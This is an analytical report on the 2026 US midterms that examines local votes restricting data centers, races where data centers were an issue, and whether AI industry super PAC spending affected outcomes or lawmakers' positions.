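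| Kind of measure | Where | What the result requires of local officials |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 3 in Ohio, 1 in California, 1 in Florida | Refuse every new data center |
| Partial ban | 8 in Ohio, 3 in Kansas, 1 in Maine | Refuse the projects it covers, often those above 25 megawatts |
| Moratorium | 3 in Maine | Stop approvals for six months |
| Vote on a particular site or deal | 5 in Ohio, 1 in Nevada | Keep the old land use rules, or drop the terms voters rejected |
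| Voter approval | 1 in Ohio, 1 in Wisconsin | Hold a public vote before certain large developments |
| New zoning | 2 in Ohio | Allow data centers only on land zoned for them |
| Financial guarantee | 1 in Ohio | Demand a guarantee from large data centers that want certain tax breaks |
| Advisory question | 7 in Illinois, 1 in New Jersey, 1 in Ohio | Nothing |

Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, adopted a 25-megawatt limit, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). That limit rules out almost any large AI data center. Trapnell also lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Ballotpedia counts three, probably because Ballotpedia treats bans with narrow exceptions as partial. One of the Kansas measures banned a type of battery storage, not data centers.

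Some bans will be harder to undo than others. Edgewater, Florida, put its ban in the city charter, which usually takes another public vote to change, while a council can often repeal an ordinary ordinance without one. State legislatures can often override local bans, and a developer can still look to the next town.

Most of the votes weren't close. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 measures, more than Ballotpedia does, and finds that the restricting side won 46 of them, with 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. At least half of the difference between the two counts comes from Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia lists three.

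In Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent of more than 10,000 voters favored restrictions. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the council's rezoning of about 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. The closest result was in Sprigg Township, Ohio, where 53 percent of 627 voters approved zoning. Without zoning, residents could not have influenced plans to put a data center on the site of a former power plant.

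*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported that 77 percent of voters rejected data centers. That figure is probably the median town's result. Mahoney cites a tracker that Lundry built, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which uses the median so that a small village counts as much as a city.

### The one exception

Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where the side favoring restrictions lost. About 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. The rule would have covered data centers, but the ballot question didn't mention them, and the vote didn't approve one.

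Lundry found that the restricting side averaged 76 percent when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent when it didn't. Much of that gap comes from Harwood, without which the second average rises to about 69 percent. The measures that didn't use the words were also often about procedure, which voters may find less urgent than a ban. Excluding Harwood, restrictions averaged 79 percent in votes on specific projects and 57 percent in votes on procedure.

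### Would other towns have voted the same way?

The places that hold these votes are not a random sample. Mahoney reported that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so residents were worried enough to collect signatures, often because of a nearby project. A town that benefits from data center taxes has little reason to hold a vote.

Still, the results are close to what polls would predict. The median vote for restricting data centers was 77 percent, almost the same as the 76 percent of voters nationwide who said in the NBC News exit poll that they would oppose a data center in their community. Bans on data centers above a size limit averaged 71 percent support, while a statewide ban on those above 25 megawatts had 72 percent support among people with an opinion in Ohio Northern University's October poll. Undecided voters often end up voting no, so the comparison is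 rough, but it suggests that many other towns would have passed similar measures.

Voters had favored limits in all six local votes held before November, Bonatesta found. One was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI planned to build. In April, 66 percent of voters there supported requiring public approval for tax increment districts over $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). These districts use future growth in property taxes to pay for development.

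### Ohio

Build American AI had started its campaign in Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin, and Democrats won the main statewide races in all three.

In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by about five points, according to Lundry. (Early reports gave a margin of 1.9 points because 12 percent of the vote was still uncounted.) Trump had carried the state by 11.2 points in 2024 (Stevenson 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). Brown had made data centers central to the campaign and called Husted "the face of data centers."

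According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate. That figure must include groups besides the crypto super PAC Fairshake, because White puts Fairshake's combined losses in Ohio and two House races at $58.6 million. After Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

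Crypto donors spent this money to oppose Brown over crypto, not to defend data centers. Build American AI did try to make the case for data centers. Ruddock says it "went big in Ohio" and cites an analysis by the news site DeSmog that put its television spending at $2.54 million or more. That is about 4 percent of what the crypto industry spent on the race.

The Republican committee had said in its August memo that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was instead that "Trump's popularity has plummeted." *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) credited Brown's focus on affordability. That overlaps with the data center explanation, since most Ohioans expected data centers to raise local power and water costs.

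Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa, so Brown's victory doesn't need an explanation specific to Ohio. Amy Acton, who had proposed a conditional moratorium, won the Ohio governor's race.

### Kansas

Kansas had the closest of these races. Democrat Cindy Holscher beat Republican Ty Masterson by fewer than 8,000 votes, and the Associated Press didn't call the result until November 12.

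Both candidates supported incentives for data centers as state senators in 2025. Holscher later called for a statewide pause, while Masterson opposed one and proposed writing protections into law, including long-term power contracts and special electricity rates. In October, Holscher called Masterson a "stooge for big tech," according to *Republican backed by pro-data center group loses tight governor race* (Gibbs, 2026).

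Building the Future, the super PAC that Build American AI announced in August, spent a reported $1.5 million supporting Masterson. It spent about the same on the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Transformer's tracker lists $2.51 million for the group, but that total probably excludes the Kansas money because groups don't report spending on governors' races to the FEC.

Gibbs found no direct evidence that data centers decided the race, though one resident told a local television station that they were "the defining moment" of the election. Kansas Democrats also won their first Senate race since 1932 and unseated the state's attorney general (Hanna, 2026, *It's official*). But Holscher was running against a 60-year pattern in which the other party won the office whenever a Kansas governor retired or reached the term limit. The margin was less than one percentage point, so data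 centers could have made the difference, as could many other factors.

### Wisconsin

In Wisconsin's governor's race, Democrat David Crowley beat Republican Tom Tiffany, who conceded on election night, according to MPR News' *Democrat David Crowley declares victory in Wisconsin governor's race over Trump ally* (2026). Wisconsin Watch's *Live results* (2026) reported that Democrats took full control of the state government.

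This race is the weakest evidence of how voters viewed data centers. Both candidates talked about them constantly, but their positions were so similar that someone voting only on that issue would have had trouble choosing between them.

The vote in Janesville was a clearer test. Residents voted to require public approval for a proposed data center on a former General Motors site if the project would cost more than $450 million.

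### Texas

The industry's most serious loss was in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data center construction. She promised a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Other Texas Democrats who had campaigned on the issue also won. James Talarico, the senator-elect, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. The incoming agriculture commissioner, the first Democrat to win that office in 40 years, had offered to help towns fight projects. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same politicians closing schools and "giving billions to data centers."

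By then, Abbott had stopped defending the industry. He had paused grid approvals in August and environmental permits in September, so Texans were choosing between a governor who had paused much of the construction and a challenger who wanted a longer pause. Abbott lost despite changing his position, perhaps because voters didn't believe the change or were voting on something else.

### Data centers or a national swing?

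Democrats gained ground almost everywhere. Bonatesta reported that by November 5 they had a net gain of 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had no net gain in any chamber. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic win, although few people predicted its size.

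Voters gave very different answers about the importance of data centers depending on how pollsters asked:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Were AI and data centers a factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% said crucial or major, including 23% crucial |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centers crucial to your vote? | About 1 in 4 said yes |
| TrueDot.ai | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% said "a lot" or "some" |
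| TrueDot.ai | The same, asked only of people who had first said their vote was influenced | 33% of everyone in this group said it was influenced |
| TrueDot.ai | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% said data centers |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters and had an interest in a low number. But the 57 and 33 percent come from two random halves of the same survey, so OpenAI's sponsorship doesn't explain the gap between them. Many people will say an issue mattered at least somewhat if the question assumes it did. NBC's 56 percent may be too high for the same reason. In that poll, about 90 percent also called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major.

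CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. That doesn't show that the issue won votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers. In the same exit poll that Lundry cites, 62 percent of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community, but Republicans still mostly voted for their party.

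The advocacy group Climate Power said a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That advantage does not necessarily mean the issue changed many votes.

Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, studied how 1,540 counties in 16 states voted. Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same states, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). The pattern appeared in 25 of the 27 races for governor and Senate.

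Data centers may be in counties that were moving toward Democrats anyway. In strongly Republican counties with proposed projects, the gap was 1.1 points after Humans First adjusted for past voting, population, race and whether a county was rural. Republican vote totals fell further in strongly Republican counties with data centers than in similar counties without them, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home or skipped these races and few switched parties. Humans First, which campaigns on AI, said its findings didn't prove that data centers caused the differences.

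An effect of about 2 points is small compared with the shift of about 16 points in Ohio between Trump's margin in 2024 and Brown's in 2026, but it could have been enough to decide the governor's race in Kansas. About a million people usually vote for governor there, so a 2.2-point shift would account for the whole margin if counties with data centers cast a little over a third of the vote. However, we don't know whether Kansas followed the national pattern.

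The county comparison would miss any effect data centers had on voters everywhere, for example through advertising. The Tech Oversight Project found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for Congress and governor, and many of the ads tied Republicans to data centers. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that data centers were useful in attack ads but probably didn't flip many votes.

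Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst argue in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. Their survey is from August, so it measured opposition to data centers but not how anyone voted.

Republicans who opposed data centers lost too. In Michigan, Mike Rogers supported a one-year moratorium on data centers and still lost the Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed. Republicans probably lost some votes over data centers, but Democrats would have won most of these races without the issue.

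### What happened next

AI and data center stocks fell sharply after the election. Stanciuc reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers had about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity. In Texas, Hinojosa's moratorium could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned projects, according to the data company Cleanview, though developers would probably never have built all of them. Large sites already under construction in the state include the 1.82-gigawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6.4-gigawatt Nexus Hubbard, which is mostly for Anthropic.

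Apart from the return of permit reviews in Texas, little changed immediately at the state level, because the new governors don't take office until January. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia, Hannah Pingree in Maine and Holscher in Kansas had all called for pauses. Hinojosa's pause could last for months, since the legislative session that would write the new rules ends in mid-2027.

Georgia's new utility regulators may matter as much as its governor. Democrats won a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission, giving them control for the first time since 1996. The commission sets rates for the state's largest electric utility, so it can decide how much households pay toward the cost of serving data centers.

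Local governments moved faster. Gibbs reported that towns and counties in Oklahoma, Tennessee, Idaho and Iowa had paused projects or tightened their rules by November 13. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center of up to 1,400 megawatts, had also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who supported it.

Technology companies could also expect more scrutiny from a Democratic Congress. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said their chief executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas." The American Infrastructure Alliance, the lobbying group OpenAI helped form in October, faced several incoming governors who wanted to pause data center construction.

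More local votes were due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, was to decide whether to authorize bonds for two data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on a ban.

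## How did the candidates backed by AI money do, and did the money matter?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, White found. By late October, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Axios had suggested in July that the biggest spending might still be ahead, because the groups had millions of dollars left.

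Bot Mutiny reported that, as of October 26, Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of the $8.5 million, which leaves about $1.1 million for Public First. Leading the Future's general election spending eventually reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED reporting that Stan cites.

In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The other 95 percent didn't necessarily go to safe seats, because it includes everything the groups spent on primaries, some of them very close. If the 5 percent refers to the two networks' combined $59.2 million, it is about $3 million, or roughly a third of what they had spent on the general election.

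### Why the networks held back

Sledge's explanation is that the groups realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two organizers who campaigned against candidates with industry support, makes a similar argument. Citing The San Francisco Standard, the article says Leading the Future pulled back a few weeks before the vote for fear that its support would hurt candidates. The article gets Greg Brockman's job title wrong, but the fear was reasonable, since opponents were already running ads about the network's money.

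The other explanation is that the networks chose safe seats on purpose. Sledge himself suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the goal might be to gain a few friends in Congress, where it can be "just as good to have a few people who can stop regulation." A safe incumbent will still be in office in two years and may remember who helped. White found that no major crypto or AI network backed an underdog. Think Big, for example, spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary he led by 15 to 20 points.

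Leading the Future also had a reason unrelated to public opinion to avoid close general elections. It wants allies in both parties, and helping a Republican win a seat that could decide control of Congress would anger the Democrats it hoped to work with. Backing one Republican over another in a primary is much less likely to anger them.

A preference for safe seats probably explains where the money went, but not why the network finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, because there were plenty of other safe incumbents to support. Fear of a backlash probably explains the unspent money better, though the network may also have been saving for 2028 after the Brockmans stopped giving.

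### The bet on Darline Graham

Among candidates in contested general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her, Stan reported. One of them, Building the Future, which Build American AI had announced in August, spent about $1.5 million of that. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a lower total of nearly $4.1 million, which may not include all the late spending.

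By either count, Graham received by far the most support. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put his support from pro-AI groups at $4.5 million a few days before the vote, more than three times what any other candidate had received.

Backing Graham looked fairly safe at first. Trump had carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024. In mid-September, the seat was still widely considered reliably Republican, though some polls had encouraged Democrats, according to *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger* (Wu, 2026). Graham had needed a runoff to win her party's nomination, and AI money had supported her there too.

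By late September, a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million on Graham, according to *Data Center Darline*, an attack site that linked to the campaign of her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews. If that figure was complete, more than three-quarters of the $4.8 million came in the last five weeks, as the race became competitive. So the network may have started spending on Graham when her race looked safe, before it became the contested race where the network spent the most.

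The site attacked Graham over the money, naming Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the super PAC's donors and accusing them of trying to buy the seat. It also quoted Graham saying "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers." Andrews started using the nickname "Data Center Darline."

Andrews won even though Graham had outside help from a Republican super PAC as well as AI groups. The super PAC put $5 million into the race while Trump was stepping up his attacks on Andrews, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate*.

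The $4.8 million in AI money wasn't enough to save Graham, and we can't tell whether it made the loss smaller or larger. Andrews could have used Graham's own words to make data centers an issue even if no super PAC had been involved. Democrats also took Republican Senate seats in North Carolina, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Maine the same night (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

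### North Carolina, Colorado and Alabama

AI money in a primary can draw opposition in the general election, as it did for Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st District. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help her win the Republican nomination. Guardrails Alliance, which tries to make AI money a liability, then spent $612,000 opposing her in the general election, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. White lists no spending by Leading the Future to defend her in the fall.

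At least one ad attacked Buckhout for her AI super PAC backing, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026). The project, which openly wanted Democrats to win, counted only two Democratic ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. It reported that some estimates put 2026 spending on ads about AI and tech accountability at $60 million. Many campaigns must have thought this message worked, because they usually test a message before paying to air it.

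Public First did better in Colorado's 8th District, where its network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Evans lost to Democrat Manny Rutinel, who had also received $977,000 in support during his primary from Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back. White points out that Leading the Future wouldn't count this as a win for AI money, because the two sides want different rules.

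Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, a Republican, win his primary in Alabama's 2nd District, which had been redrawn to favor his party. He lost the general election to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures. Public First had set out to show that Republicans could support AI safeguards too, so his loss was a setback for the network, even though its preferred policies were popular that year.

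Some smaller groups had clearer records. Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative ally of Leading the Future, supported Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. It spent the most on Mike Rogers in Michigan, at just over $1 million, and Susan Collins in Maine, at $810,000. In Kansas, it bought an ad that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit." Guardrails Alliance, which opposed Buckhout, had also opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. In These Times reported that Gomez lost to a more progressive candidate.

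### Why a win rate misleads

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC whose methods Leading the Future borrowed, gave an industry newsletter an impressive statistic. The network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White then separated the races by how close they were expected to be:

| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
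| Its candidate was a likely or clear favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All races | 92 | 84 | 91% |

(White's figures add up to one race and two wins fewer than Fairshake's.)

Fairshake's win rate came almost entirely from the 74 favorites it supported. If it had lost all 18 competitive races, it could still have advertised a win rate of 80 percent. If it had won half of them, the rate would have been 90 percent, almost the same as its real result. Supporting another 50 sure winners would have raised that 90 percent to 94 without changing who sat in Congress.

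Even 10 out of 18 isn't much evidence of influence. If each competitive race were a coin toss, someone picking sides at random would get at least 10 right about 41 percent of the time.

Counting races also gives a $150,000 ad for a safe incumbent the same weight as a campaign costing tens of millions. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost, mostly because of a few expensive defeats. It lost three of its four competitive general elections. Its one win was in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging Senator Pete Ricketts. According to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), crypto groups as a whole had built up about $260 million, so they had a lot left over.

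When crypto and AI money are combined, the success rate is again higher by seat than by dollar. White reports in *Election results* that the groups' primary spending achieved its goal in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side.

### The AI networks by the same measure

In the primaries, 25 of 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won by July 9, an even higher win rate than Fairshake's. Public First's candidates won 10 of 11 races, about the same rate as Fairshake's, but the group had spent about two-thirds of its money on the one who lost, Alex Bores.

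White's list of competitive federal races allows a similar comparison for November, using the results called by the morning after the election. A race counts as competitive here if the Cook Political Report, an independent election rater, considered it a toss-up or gave one side only a slight edge.

| Race | Network | Its position and spending | When it spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | For Graham, up to $4.8 million | Runoff and general election | Lost |
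| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | For Buckhout, $509,000 | Primary | Lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | Against Evans, $600,000 | General election | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For Ricketts, $263,000 | Primary | Won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | For Marques, $960,000 | Primary | Lost in November |

Leading the Future lost both of its races, and Public First won two of three. If we count only races in which each network spent money in the general election, Leading the Future lost one and Public First won one. Leading the Future would have another loss if we included Ty Masterson, the Republican who narrowly lost the Kansas governor's race with $1.5 million in help from Building the Future. Either way, there are too few races to draw conclusions about strategy.

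A candidate's party predicted the results much better than the source of the AI money did. AI-funded groups, including the smaller ones, supported or opposed a Republican in nine of the competitive races White lists, and the Republican lost eight. The exception was Ricketts, whose opponent wasn't a Democrat. Stan reported that Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, found much the same in Fortune's tally of the closest races, where most Republicans backed by either side lost.

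The morning after the vote, NBC projected that Democrats would win at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. In a wave that large, a political network that opposed Republicans would have looked effective whatever its ads did. Measuring the money's effect would require knowing how each candidate would have done without it, which election results alone can't show.

### What research says about campaign money

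*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments that tested whether campaign contact changes how people vote. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts some voters chosen at random and leaves others alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote or say they will vote. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

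Kalla and Broockman argue that by November most voters already know which party they prefer, and one more message rarely changes that. They found signs of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. They also found an exception in general elections when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and a campaign worked hard to find voters who might care. Publicly supporting data centers in 2026 might have been that kind of position, in which case the exception helped the industry's opponents.

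Most of these experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, while super PACs spend heavily on television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, studied ads from 2000 to 2018. It compared neighboring counties in different television markets, which see different numbers of ads. Candidates did gain votes when they had more ads than their opponents, and the effect was much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about the candidates.

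These findings are compatible if ads have a small effect that matters only when one side has a big advertising advantage and the race is close. Such an advantage is rare in a Senate race, because both parties spend heavily and their ads largely cancel out. It is more common in an open House primary, where a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a large share of all the advertising. In Chris Gober's Texas primary, for example, Leading the Future paid for nearly half of the ads supporting him.

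The timing of ads also matters. During Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 reelection campaign, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where about $2 million of advertising ran. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that the ads had a strong effect on voters' preferences, which faded within a couple of weeks. Groups therefore have good reason to spend late, as Public First did for Bores, but late ads help only if opponents don't buy just as many.

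Consistent with this research, the AI networks put most of their money into primaries, where it is most likely to change the result. A possible reason to support candidates who were already certain to win is to gain access to them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to take part when the group revealed that the people attending were donors.

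Unlike an ordinary donation, a super PAC's spending never goes to the candidate, and getting a meeting doesn't mean getting a vote. But if a few small donors can get a senior aide's attention, a group that has spent half a million dollars on an incumbent's reelection probably can too.

### Did the money change any lawmaker's position?

Money can influence lawmakers even if it never changes an election. In Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan's model, from *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), an interest group threatens to support a politician's opponent unless the politician does what it wants. If the politician believes the threat and gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money. Actual spending therefore reflects only part of the group's influence, and a race with little spending may be one in which the threat worked.

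This is the best argument for taking the AI networks seriously despite their losses in November, but it is hard to test because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has no reason to say so. A good study would compare how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after the networks began spending, both in states the networks targeted and in similar states they didn't. No such study is known.

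The public record contains no clear case of a member of Congress changing position on AI because of the money. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, once before Leading the Future existed and once during the group's $10 million campaign for preemption.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul comes closest to an example. She had legislators weaken the RAISE Act, Bores's AI safety law, a few weeks after Leading the Future made Bores its first target. But no known evidence connects her decision to the super PAC, and technology companies had other ways to lobby her. In July 2026, she paused permits for large data centers, which a governor frightened of the AI industry probably wouldn't have done.

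Other politicians moved away from the industry during the campaign. Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped defending data centers and paused grid approvals for them. Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican who had received donations from technology executives, voted to stop states from regulating AI, according to In These Times. He later boasted of voting against tax money for data centers, and he lost too. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his state Senate primary while attacking AI super PACs and planned to keep working on AI policy in his new job, Axios reported.

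Sledge noticed the same thing in the general election, where candidates competed to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety. Voters were putting more pressure on politicians than the super PACs were, at least in public.

The threat may also have become less credible. White argues that much of Fairshake's power came from lawmakers' fear of it, which they now have less reason to feel. That argument applies at least as well to Leading the Future. The group helped keep Bores out of Congress but gave him a national platform in the process, and he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." A legislator considering sponsoring a similar bill could reasonably see both a danger and an opportunity in his experience.

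The threat of AI-funded ads could still be deterring politicians we don't hear about from opposing the industry. A first-term state legislator with a small budget has much more to fear from a $500,000 ad campaign than a governor does. The members of Congress elected with AI money haven't taken office yet, so it is too early to compare their votes with their colleagues'. Newsweek has scored current members' positions on AI from one to five, with five the most favorable to the industry. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, Rouhandeh reported. Those scores could be a useful baseline for judging what the newcomers do.

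### What the networks said, and what they have left

Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." The industry's side did lose its biggest contested race, and voters rejected data centers nearly everywhere they were on the ballot. But Public First had little to do with the wave it was celebrating. It had spent only about $1.1 million on the general election by late October, and its support didn't save Marques, a Republican, either.

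In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. The admission was notable because half of Leading the Future's money in 2025 came from OpenAI's president and his wife. It also suited OpenAI, which had spent months trying to distance itself from the group. Altman was presumably thinking of the Bores race, the public's view of AI or the anger among his own staff.

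After the vote, Chow (2026) similarly concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the well-funded groups supporting faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories. That is a fair description of the general election, but in the primaries these groups mostly got the nominees they wanted, including some for safe seats who will be in Congress in January.

Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, Stan reported, down from $34 million across its network in the last figures published before the vote. Citation Needed's figure of $0 for the network's cash must therefore reflect missing data.

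Outside donors had given the network's super PACs about $76 million. The super PACs had spent $37.6 million on ads in federal races and still had $20 million in the bank, so they had spent roughly $18 million on other things. Some of that went to Florida and other state races and some to Build American AI. The rest presumably paid for costs such as polling, consultants and lawyers.

Twenty million dollars is less than half of what Leading the Future had at the start of 2026. It would still pay for two campaigns as large as the one against Bores, or many more state legislative campaigns, which cost far less. Andreessen and Horowitz could also replace that amount with a single gift, as they did in February.

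### Federal preemption after the vote

Congress is not known to have passed any law overriding state AI laws between the election and early December. The old Congress, with Republican majorities in both chambers, sits until January 3, 2027. Its leaders could try to attach such a law to a bill that has to pass, as they tried to do with the defense bill in 2025. They would again need Democratic votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans hold 53 seats. Democrats are about to take control and have little reason to help now when they could write their own version next year.

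The new Democratic majorities make a law that simply blocks state rules very unlikely, but they don't make strong federal rules likely. Democrats will be short of 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House if everyone votes. With 258 seats, the minimum that NBC projected, Democrats would be 32 votes short even if they all agreed.

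A stalemate is therefore the most likely result, at least on the main question. Fortune (2026) suggested after the Bores race that a slow-moving Congress favors Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favors Anthropic and Public First. But as long as Congress does nothing, states keep writing their own AI laws, which Leading the Future spent more than a year and tens of millions of dollars trying to prevent.

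A narrower deal is possible. Both networks support some guardrails, including online protections for children, and many Democrats have already backed a children's safety bill that lets states go further than the federal standard. The hard part will be settling what the industry must accept in return for a single set of rules. Before the election, it could hope that a friendly Congress would pass preemption with few conditions. Now it needs votes from Democrats, many of whom won after promising to be tougher on AI companies.

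Trump can still challenge state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to fight them in court, and the election didn't change that. If those lawsuits fail, the industry's remaining options are to negotiate with the new majority in Congress or to persuade the states one at a time.
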